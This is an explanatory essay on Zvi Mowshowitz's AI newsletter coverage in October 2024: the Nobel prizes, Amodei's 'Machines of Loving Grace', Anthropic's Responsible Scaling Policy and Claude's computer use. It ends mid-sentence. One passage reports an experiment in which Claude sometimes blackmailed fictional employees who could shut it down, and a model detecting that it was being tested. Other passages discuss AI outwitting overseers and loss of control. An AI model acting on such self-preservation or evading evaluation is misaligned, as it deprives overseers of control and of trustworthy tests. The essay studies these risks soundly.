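# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI coverage in October 2024: Machines of Loving Grace, the Nobel Prizes and computer use

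## The newsletter and its Nobel Prize issue

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a Substack newsletter that he describes as primarily a blog about AI, and cross-posts it to LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk. Its main feature is a long weekly issue in which he quotes and comments on the week's announcements, papers and arguments, many of them from the social network X. In October 2024 he covered two Nobel Prizes for work on AI, a much-discussed essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that could operate a computer, and several disputes over regulation.

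Each weekly issue follows roughly the same order. It opens with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", on practical uses people have found, and a companion section on failures. Mowshowitz uses "mundane" for everything short of catastrophe or the transformation of society. Next come deepfakes, jobs, new products and company news, then speculation about the future, regulation and the week's podcasts. The later sections cover arguments about risk, under headings such as "Rhetorical Innovation" and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult", and the issue ends with jokes. The last issue of the month had 26 headings. Mowshowitz expects readers to skip parts, and he bolds those he thinks are unusually important. The format lets him cover almost everything within days, but he often works from someone else's summary of a paper, and some mistakes get through.

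Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about the AI of the day but alarmed about what comes after it. In *AI #84*, he wrote that an average 16-year-old would already learn more at home with AI tools, textbooks and a reachable adult than at a typical school. More than once that month, he criticized himself for using the models too little. He opposes much regulation of everyday AI, including a large part of the European Union's AI Act. He worries little about scam calls and deepfakes because he thinks society can wait for some damage and then adjust.

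Mowshowitz treats existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, differently because nobody gets to adjust afterwards. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a standalone post from the same month, he wrote that good outcomes are possible but that people will have to engineer them. His reasoning is partly technical. Improvised fixes work tolerably for alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, in current models, but he does not expect them to hold for systems smarter than people. He endorsed a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, with space probes, which engineers test at length on the ground but cannot repair after launch, when conditions are different. He quoted a commenter who objected that the training of neural networks is unusually forgiving of error. Mowshowitz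 accepted this for training that makes models capable, where developers can tinker until a run works, but not for alignment, where he thinks the target is narrow.

The other part is economic. Once AIs do a task better than people, anyone who declines to hand it over loses to someone who does, so competition moves power to the AIs. This argument doesn't depend on any AI seizing control, and even readers who think alignment will be easy need to answer it.

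The month's first post, on Tuesday, October 1, covered the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The weekly issues, which usually appear on Thursdays, were AI #84 (October 3), AI #85, "AI Wins the Nobel Prize" (October 10), AI #86 (October 17), AI #87 (late October) and AI #88 (October 31). The analysis of Achiam's statements accompanied AI #85, and Monthly Roundup #23, mostly about subjects other than AI, came out mid-month. In the week of October 21, Mowshowitz added separate posts on OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and on the new Claude models.

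### The Nobel Prizes

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the 2024 physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the citation quoted in the forum post *Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton Awarded Nobel Prizes*. Hopfield had devised a network that stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* explains that Hinton used this network as the foundation for the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the characteristic features of its data from examples.

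The Academy gave half of the chemistry prize to David Baker for computational protein design. The other half went to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Mowshowitz wrongly wrote that all three men had won for AlphaFold. Baker works in the opposite direction, starting with a desired shape and looking for a sequence that will fold into it.

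Mowshowitz called the chemistry prize "an obviously worthy award". Many people had objected to the physics prize, saying that neural networks are not physics, and some suspected that the committee wanted to borrow AI's prestige or had run out of physics worth honouring. He mostly sided with the prize's supporters, arguing that there is no Nobel Prize for computer science, so an achievement of this size has to be honoured in another category. He granted that both awards came a little sooner than is customary. His argument about categories is a reason to honour Hinton, but it doesn't show that the work is physics. A better defence, which he mentioned only in passing, is that both networks use mathematics from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution describes how likely a system is to be in a state of a given energy.

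Mowshowitz was more interested in what people would do with the prize. Hinton had already been warning that AI might escape human control, and he repeated the warning at once. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024), he told a press conference that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Mowshowitz shares that worry, but he asked everyone, "in vain" as he put it, not to say "Nobel Prize winner" each time they named Hinton, and not to argue from Hinton's authority. He allowed an exception for answering people who themselves argue from authority, or from the lack of it.

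A week later the same problem arose with a laureate on the other side of the debate, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects little growth from AI. He shared the economics prize for work on how institutions affect prosperity. In AI #86 Mowshowitz complained that people would now attach the words "Nobel prize winning" to what he called Acemoglu's "absurdly awful" opinions on AI. Greenspun (2025), a blog post, quotes an MIT Technology Review article that did much the same with its headline, "A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence". In the article, Acemoglu expects AI to add 1.1% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years. Mowshowitz's complaint is consistent with his request about Hinton, but both are weakened by his exception, which allows one side to cite its laureate once the other has done so, because by mid-October each side had one. Calling Acemoglu's opinions "absurdly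 awful" also doesn't answer his estimate, so one has to look for an answer in Mowshowitz's own numbers.

### A calculation about productivity

In AI #85, Mowshowitz cited a survey by Oliver Giesecke, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It covered more than 1,000 employees of state and local governments, school districts and higher education in 12 American states. Giesecke (2024), in *AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reported that 25.6% of them used generative AI for work and 16.5% used it at least once a week. When asked about time saved, 6.9% gave the highest answer, two hours or more a day, and 43.6% said between zero and two hours.

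Mowshowitz took the 6.9% as a share of the whole workforce. Two hours is 25% of an eight-hour day, so if 7% of workers save that much, the total saving is 1.75% of working time, which he called a floor. Since private firms use AI more than governments do, he concluded that this was "very strong evidence" that AI had already raised productivity by 2% or more, and that GDP should rise by a similar amount. He also passed on an estimate of 8% from the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad.

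Mowshowitz's calculation almost certainly uses the wrong base. The two groups who reported saving time add up to 50.5%, but only about a quarter of the employees used AI at all, so the percentages must refer to users. Giesecke's slides omit the base, and the Hoover Institution confused matters by referring to "about 7 percent of civil service respondents". Just before his calculation, Mowshowitz correctly wrote that about half "of those using it" claimed to be more productive, but he then changed the base without noticing. With the right base, the floor is 0.256 × 0.069 × 0.25, or about 0.4%.

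That figure leaves out everyone who saves less than two hours. If this larger group saves one hour a day on average, which is the midpoint and may be generous, it adds another 1.4%, for a total of about 1.8%. A figure near Mowshowitz's 2% is therefore still possible, but as an optimistic estimate based on workers' self-reports and no longer as a minimum. It also describes a one-time increase in output per hour rather than a yearly growth rate.

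The resulting gain in GDP would be smaller still. A commenter on LessWrong noted that labour accounts for only about 60% of American GDP, that not all labour is cognitive, that not all cognitive work yields returns immediately, and that people may use the time they save to work less, and suggested dividing the gain in cognitive productivity by about four. Dividing the corrected floor by four leaves 0.1% of GDP. The full discount is probably too large here, because Giesecke's sample already includes corrections officers and maintenance staff, who hardly use AI, so the discount would count them twice.

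Three weeks later, in AI #88, Mowshowitz did not believe a similar number. He quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had derived a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points from another study of AI adoption. Mowshowitz replied that adoption could hardly be ten times slower than the personal computer's if the tool made its users 25% more productive. The corrected floor from his own example falls inside Narayanan's range.

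The correction does not prove Acemoglu right either. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.05% a year, or about 0.5% in a decade. If Giesecke's users reported their savings accurately and the rest of the economy resembled them, AI had already raised productivity by 0.4% by October 2024. That is a big assumption, since people are poor judges of how they use their time. Better measurement had not settled the question by 2026, when the newsletter Import AI summarised a paper on why very fast growth in the American AI economy is hard to see in GDP.

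### Open weights

The same issue contains a short argument about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot undo such a release. Mowshowitz conceded that the open models released so far had done more good than harm, but he worried that each harmless release would be used to justify a more capable one. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it does more harm than society can absorb, and the damage may appear slowly, after the weights have spread. A policy of continuing until something goes wrong could therefore make a very large mistake almost certain.

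To illustrate the argument, suppose that each release carries a 10% chance of grave harm and that every harmless release leads to another. The chance of grave harm is then 41% within five releases and 88% within twenty. Mowshowitz's own estimate, setting aside national security and American competitiveness, was that a GPT-5-generation model had an over 50% chance of proving mostly fine in open release.

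The central question is what people can learn from a harmless release. A defender of open models can reply that the chances of harm from each release are not independent, because trouble would probably appear in small ways first and give developers time to stop. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning for scam calls but rejects it here, because releasing an open model is irreversible and he sees no sign that developers would recognise when to stop.

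In late 2026, the best open models trail the strongest closed ones by only some months. They are well past the level he was discussing, and no catastrophe has followed. His guess that such a release would probably go well looks sound, and so does his prediction that success would encourage more releases. His claim about irreversible damage is harder to test. The absence of a disaster so far cannot refute it, because he expected a series of harmless releases before the bad one.

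### Two corrections

In AI #85, Mowshowitz also apologized for two errors he had made the week before. He had misread an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and thought Joshua Achiam was the company's new head of alignment. Achiam was head of mission alignment, a different post, and Mia Glaese had taken over alignment research. The worse error was concluding that Achiam did not believe in the risk of doom from misaligned AI at all, based on a November 2022 message in which Achiam put the chance of it happening by 2032 below 0.000001%. Mowshowitz had written that if Achiam still held such views, it was "perhaps the worst possible sign" about OpenAI. He had tried and failed to reach Achiam for comment, and had not searched for other statements by him.

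Mowshowitz then did the search, added a note to the original passage, and published the results after Achiam had checked a draft for major errors. Achiam had written in 2023 that existential risk "is real, even if unlikely", and in 2024 that unconcerned optimism was indefensible. His tiny probability referred to everyone being dead within ten years; over a century, he would say only that the chance was much less than 100%. Mowshowitz still disagreed with much of this. He argued that no one's model of the future is reliable enough to support odds of one in a million, and that the ordinary safety practices of other engineering fields, which Achiam trusted, are necessary but insufficient.

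Some of the new post is less substantial than the apology deserved. Mowshowitz asked two chatbots to grade Yudkowsky's technical predictions, to rebut Achiam's remark that most of them had failed. He reported that both chatbots leaned towards "mostly true". A chatbot's overall grade is weak evidence, and Mowshowitz said he was using this approach instead of arguing the details.

A reader supplied the other correction. In AI #87 Mowshowitz relayed a thread claiming that a chess-playing neural network had become stronger than the version of the Stockfish chess program it had learned to imitate. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, and had trained networks to predict those estimates. The trained network scores every legal move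 and plays the best, without searching ahead. On the chess site Lichess, their largest network earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. The Stockfish version it learned from earned 2713 against programs. The network's 2895 can't be compared directly with Stockfish's 2713 because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Against programs, the network is rated 414 points lower than that version of Stockfish, and under the standard rating formula it would take about 8% of the points in a match between them.

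The LessWrong reader became suspicious before opening the paper, because in games like chess a program that searches ahead almost always beats one that does not. The thread's author had misread the table of results and later retracted the claim in a much less prominent post.

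## His response to Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how good the future could be if nothing went badly wrong with AI. Until then he had mostly talked about risks, partly because he thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits, and partly because an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist. He wrote the essay to give people something to hope for as well as something to fear. Mowshowitz made it the main subject of AI #86. He liked it overall but thought Amodei had assumed away the hardest problem.

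### What Amodei predicted

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and instead writes about "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do from a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. It works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his predictions cover the five to ten years after it exists.

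Amodei doubts that powerful AI would transform the world in days, but he also doubts that it would change little. For each field he asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else holds progress back. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people and laws get in the way. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over the years, but never the laws of physics.

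Amodei's most detailed forecast is for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. He argues that more talent would bring these discoveries sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. If powerful AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, five to ten years will bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He expects this to include the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

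He expects neuroscience to move at the same pace and to cure most mental illness. He is less confident about poor countries, because intelligence can't fix corruption and weak institutions as easily. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of about $2,000, it would take roughly ten, because five years of such growth gives only $5,000. He sees no built-in tendency for AI to favour peace or democracy, so he proposes a strategy for democracies to get ahead. On work and meaning, the last of his five areas, he thinks AI will eventually do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, and that society will then need a new way of sharing out income.

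### Mowshowitz's reading, area by area

Mowshowitz expects biology to progress faster than Amodei does. He imagines a society rich enough to run many experiments at once and waste some of them, and clever enough to design them to avoid ethical and regulatory obstacles. But running experiments in parallel does not help when each depends on the last, which was Amodei's reason for caution. Their views are closer than they look, because Amodei was open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years. Mowshowitz considers the longer lifespan more important than everything else on Amodei's list combined. Barring accidents and violence, anyone who gains more than a year of life expectancy each year can live indefinitely.

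Mowshowitz mostly accepts Amodei's forecast for neuroscience, but he points out that even much-improved human minds would stay far behind the AIs, so most people would still be unable to earn enough to live on.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei worries about the wrong thing when it comes to poverty. If humans control the resources that powerful AI makes available, there will be far more than enough for everyone, and anyone who goes without will do so because others chose not to share. He doesn't much care about inequality as such. If he has two cows, it makes no difference to him that somebody else has more. This argument doesn't address Amodei's concern about delivery. Even if there is enough medicine for everyone, a corrupt ministry can keep it from reaching people. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

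Amodei is more hopeful about democracy inside countries, provided that democracies control the best AI. He argues that dictators survive by keeping people from learning how many others share their discontent, so an AI adviser that no government could block would help dissidents everywhere. Mowshowitz was "highly suspicious" of the idea that truth will favour democracy. He also cited the essayist T. Greer's objection that liberal democrats cannot win free elections in the countries where most of the world's people live. This counts against the hope that the whole world would choose liberal democracy if well informed, but less against Amodei's narrower claim about helping dissidents, since voters who reject liberal parties may still want to be rid of a dictator.

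Mowshowitz also expects trouble within established democracies. Many of their rules work only because people lack the time to enforce or exploit them fully, and AI will remove that limit. He thinks a society that had avoided the worst risks would be rich enough to fix the resulting problems.

As for meaning, Amodei points out that people already enjoy activities they are bad at and earn nothing from, such as video games and swimming. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Mowshowitz, a former professional game player, agrees that chess has survived unbeatable computers, but he doubts that this is enough. He guesses that games and projects need some ultimate reason behind them and will "ring hollow" without one. He offers this as a feeling and doesn't say what would count as an ultimate reason, so it is hard to tell whether people today have one.

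Amodei ends his essay with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture, a kind and advanced society, defeats the emperor of a brutal one at the emperor's own game. Amodei takes this to mean that decent values are a winning strategy. Mowshowitz replies that superintelligent AIs run the Culture, that its humans' values have little to do with its success, and that one of those AIs tricked and coerced the player into going to the empire. This objection leads to his main complaint, that Amodei describes a world full of superior minds and says very little about who is in charge of them.

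### The can opener

Mowshowitz says that Amodei "assumes a can opener". In the old joke, a physicist, a chemist and an economist are stranded on an island with canned food and no way to open it. The other two suggest ways of breaking the cans, and the economist says, "Assume we have a can opener." Amodei's can opener is AI that does what people want. He is open about this, and says that anyone who drops the assumption is back to talking about risks. Mowshowitz has no objection to the thought experiment as such. His objection is to Amodei's use of it in the part on governance, and it goes like this:

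1. Amodei assumes that AI is aligned and that humans stay in control, without explaining how they managed it.
2. The way they managed it largely decides which humans hold power afterwards.
3. So nobody can usefully argue about whether democracy or autocracy will win while leaving the method of control blank.

Mowshowitz gives no examples for the second step, but three cases illustrate it. If AIs obey whoever operates them, power goes to the owners of the datacentres, and an elected president with an obedient AI army may be able to stay in office without winning another election. If AIs refuse orders that conflict with the values they learned in training, the company that chose those values can thwart both presidents and dictators. If governments keep control by agreeing to limit the technology, there may be no race for the democracies to win. Amodei's forecast about democracy would need a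 different argument in each case.

The objection weakens the forecasts about medicine much less. A cancer drug works no matter who controls the AI that discovered it, although who controls the AI may affect who gets the drug.

Amodei's predictions also need at least five years in which powerful AI exists, the economy still works in a recognisable way and AI does not become vastly more capable. Mowshowitz would find that "very surprising". In a footnote, Amodei had written that he thought AI probably would help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because experiments, data and institutions would still slow progress. That is a reasonable answer about the speed of medicine but a poor one about control, since an AI far beyond the level of a genius could outwit its overseers even if cell cultures grew no faster.

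### Other readers on control and speed

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the complaint about control more harshly. He compared the essay to describing the light shows people could put on if they could shape nuclear explosions at will. He wrote that building the bomb is the easy part and that nobody has any idea how to control the explosion. Mowshowitz thought the analogy went too far but was "on point". He added that Amodei never defines his can opener, so it seems to do different things in different parts of the essay.

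The AI researcher Andrew Critch defended Amodei. He argued that people who build AI need to know what future they are fighting for, and that the essay gives them an answer, even if it is not the best reading for someone writing laws. Critch also estimated a 97% chance that the control problem is tractable and a 25% chance that nobody solves it. Mowshowitz found the 25% reasonable and the 97% absurd, and noted that Anthropic itself claims far less certainty about how hard alignment will be. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because even Critch's figures leave about a one in four chance that the control problem is never solved, and Amodei's essay assumes it will be.

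Critch's defence works if the essay describes a goal, but that is not always clear. In another footnote, Amodei wrote that some readers would find his predictions tame, and that tameness is good for society because people can absorb only so much change at once. The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that predictions should describe what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. Another reader answered that Amodei was describing a good future and predicting nothing. Mowshowitz mostly sided with Barnett. He thought a writer may describe the fastest pace that would still be healthy but has to say so, and that Amodei seemed to be estimating how fast things could go. But Amodei presents the 50 to 100 years of biology as his basic prediction and the 20% growth as a goal, and readers who miss the change can easily take the whole essay as one or the other.

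The economist Tyler Cowen thought Amodei was too optimistic about the speed of progress, because human failings and existing laws and institutions would hold it back more than Amodei allows. Mowshowitz quoted this without answering it. When Greer raised a similar doubt, Mowshowitz replied that people who say the physical world is slow mostly fail to grasp what powerful AI would mean, and called this "intelligence denialism". That reply dismisses the objection too quickly, since Amodei, who clearly doesn't underrate AI, devotes much of his essay to the same obstacles and names Cowen as a careful thinker on the subject. Amodei and Cowen disagree about how much those obstacles slow progress, and in October 2024 neither had evidence that could settle the question.

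### The coalition of democracies

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" for international politics. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

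Mowshowitz asked how the targets of this plan would react on learning of it. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, argued that instead of giving up, rival governments could seek an agreement or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. He caricatured the plan as telling the Chinese Communist Party about a long-term programme of containment and regime change, then asking it not to disrupt the programme. A government that expects to be permanently inferior has the strongest reason to act before the coalition gains its lead, while threats can still work.

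The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the race itself. He argued that since nobody knows how to control such systems, rushing to build them while hoping to find a solution along the way is suicide. His argument would hold even if China did nothing in response, while Belfield's warning would hold even if engineers had solved the control problem. A week later, in *AI #87*, Mowshowitz briefly noted a response from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed the need to work with China and the global south, and worried that the essay might help justify going too fast. Amodei does offer other countries a share of the benefits, but on the coalition's terms.

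### What Amodei has written since

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published a darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel. It covers the risks he had set aside. He denies that theory shows misalignment to be inevitable or even probable, but considers it a real danger. He cites a laboratory experiment in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down.

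Amodei also explains how he hopes people will keep control of AI. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values, studies the model's internal workings, monitors its behaviour and publishes the problems it finds, and he wants laws to bind less careful companies. He admits that testing a model before release is unreliable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. So there is now a plan, though nobody knows whether it will work. In his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called the constitution the best approach currently available but doubted that it would eventually be enough by itself. Liron Shapira, who accused Amodei in 2024 of reducing alignment almost to a footnote, was less impressed and still thinks Amodei doesn't take the chance of catastrophe seriously enough.

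Amodei has changed his account of who might misuse power. In 2024 he wrote about democracies mainly as the side that had to win. He now lists democratic governments and AI companies among the possible abusers, and would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. But he still takes the problems one at a time. After his chapter on misaligned AI, he asks readers to assume that problem is solved, then discusses who might seize power. He still hasn't answered Mowshowitz's argument that solving it would itself give somebody power.

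Mowshowitz has since added a reason to doubt that democracy would survive even if the democracies won. People have had leverage over their governments because governments needed them as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI could end that need. Amodei shares the worry and proposes progressive taxation and more philanthropy. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any distribution of wealth would restore that leverage.

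Amodei has conceded much of the premise behind Mowshowitz's objection that the world would not stay normal. He reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and says it may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. He also warns that this feedback could give the leading country an advantage that others could not overcome. Yet he still asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses around 2027 and to consider what it might do at roughly that level. Mowshowitz answered that such a country would begin improving itself at once, so studying it as a steady state over several years is "mostly asking a wrong question". His argument is stronger, because feedback strong enough to give one country an insurmountable lead would also carry AI well past the level that Amodei's forecasts assume. Mowshowitz doesn't expect this self-improvement to begin especially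 soon, and gave powerful AI a less than 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Amodei kept the coalition and justified it better. He argued that if democracies denied China chips for a few years, they could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. That partly answers Tegmark, provided the companies do use it that way while competing with one another. Mowshowitz agreed about the chips but objected to the hostile framing and to Amodei's claim that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is untenable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings, while Mowshowitz thought the remedies far too small for the danger described.

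Amodei has heeded Belfield's warning about escalation the least. He now suggests that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and he says powerful AI might be able to find and destroy nuclear submarines. A rival government that read this would have more reason to act early than it had in 2024.

Neither essay settles how much decision-making people should leave to AI. In the 2026 essay, Amodei expects AI to eventually be able to do everything, and he hopes that by then people can use it to help restructure markets so that they work for everyone. He also wants AI companies to be watched closely, because he doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for them.

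In 2024 Amodei wrote that governments should not turn their economic policy over to AI, but a few paragraphs later he imagined "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries to grow. Setting interest rates is part of governing. If the AI does it better every time, the officials who are supposed to oversee it will find it increasingly hard to justify overruling it.

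## Anthropic's revised safety policy and Claude's computer use

AI #86, the issue about Amodei's essay, also covered Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had first published the policy in September 2023, pledging not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It published a heavily revised version on October 15, 2024. A week later it released a Claude model that could operate a computer, and had to decide what the policy required for it.

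### The October 2024 revision

The policy consists of if-then rules. Each specifies an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards Anthropic must have in place once a model has that ability. Anthropic groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories. All its models were then at ASL-2, which matched industry best practice, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

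Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets two thresholds for stronger protection. A model would cross the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to move to ASL-3, which protects against misuse and against theft of the model by anyone short of a state. A model would cross the second, which concerns AI research, by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by producing two years of AI progress in one. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a single year.

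If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

The research threshold was new, but most of the other changes gave Anthropic more room for judgment. Full assessments could be six months apart instead of three. Staff no longer had to run tests fixed in advance, though they now had to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of the thresholds. The old policy would have required ASL-3 for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, while early signs of such autonomy would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

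Mowshowitz called the update "a clear step forward". He liked its four-layer plan for preventing misuse. Anthropic would vary access by user, screen prompts and answers in real time, examine suspicious conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody found a way around the other layers. He thought this reasonable for ASL-3, but noted that it guards only against bad users. The list of security measures also impressed him, although it left out the physical safety of important employees away from the office. He could see that people at Anthropic were using the policy because so many of the edits dealt with practical problems they had run into.

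His doubts concerned the height of the thresholds, the missing rules for ASL-4 and the way Anthropic changed rules that were hard to follow.

He thought the bar for AI research was "extremely high" and expected a model to reach the weapons threshold first. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for entry-level research, but it admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

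AI #86 also mentioned MLE-Bench, a new OpenAI test of a related skill. It gives models machine-learning problems from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and compares their results with those of human entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Forecasters put the chance of a model reaching 80% at 42% by the end of 2025 and 70% by the end of 2026. Those figures imply about an even chance of success in 2026 if no model had succeeded by the end of 2025. A high score would not show that a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because a competition supplies the problem and the scoring rule, both of which a researcher often has to find.

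The 2024 policy put off defining both the abilities that would require ASL-4 and the safeguards it would contain. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, suspected that Anthropic could not think of adequate safeguards without reworking its whole approach. Anthropic (2026) came close to confirming this when it wrote that it had left the higher levels largely undefined, and that one company acting alone might find their requirements impossible to meet. One example was protecting a model from the world's most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present.

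Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy had already given some support to the doubt about changing the rules. It reported four shortfalls, all minor, and in three of those areas the new policy changed the requirement Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between rounds. It had replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, and the new version no longer specified tests. It had also not established a required safety margin between its models and the thresholds, and the new policy no longer gave a number for that margin. In the fourth case, testers had failed to use standard techniques for getting the best out of a model, and Anthropic changed its practice rather than the standard. Each change is defensible, but Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would get used to making them.

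### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic loosened the policy twice more in 2025. In March it added new thresholds but withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons risk came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a general method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

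On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will no longer be able to do research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation.

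The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, when it would lose the most by pausing.

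In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before a model forced the issue, but thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer crossed a threshold without proper ones, and it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Under the new policy, it can cross the threshold first. Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and asked Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed".

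Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he granted that people could easily get the impression it was binding itself. Anthropic's own employees had given some people that impression. Oliver Habryka reported that employees had told him the policy was binding more than a dozen times, and one employee, Evan Hubinger, had scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Another, Drake Thomas, supported the new version but said that he and his colleagues had used poor judgment in making the old one sound ironclad. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for the broken promise.

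These events bear out Mowshowitz's doubt of October 2024, and he has since listed among the policy's failings that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". In 2024 Anthropic rewrote rules it had already failed to meet, but the largest change, in 2026, removed a rule before the company had to obey it. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so nobody knows whether it would ever have paused. The policy did make Anthropic build safeguards that it could afford and build alone, such as the screening of conversations about biological weapons, which came from the ASL-3 requirements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

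Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, tightening some parts and loosening others. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to approve the external reviewers. In February it had promised to show the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever undertakes a long and costly pause.

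### How Claude operated a computer

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. Government safety institutes in the United States and Britain tested it beforehand, and Anthropic judged that ASL-2 was still sufficient. Its most immediate use was programming. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), it solved 49.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, compared with 33.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic also introduced a new capability, computer use, which it offered to developers as an experiment.

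Until then, developers had mostly connected models to other software by writing a special tool for each job. With computer use, the model works with the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person:

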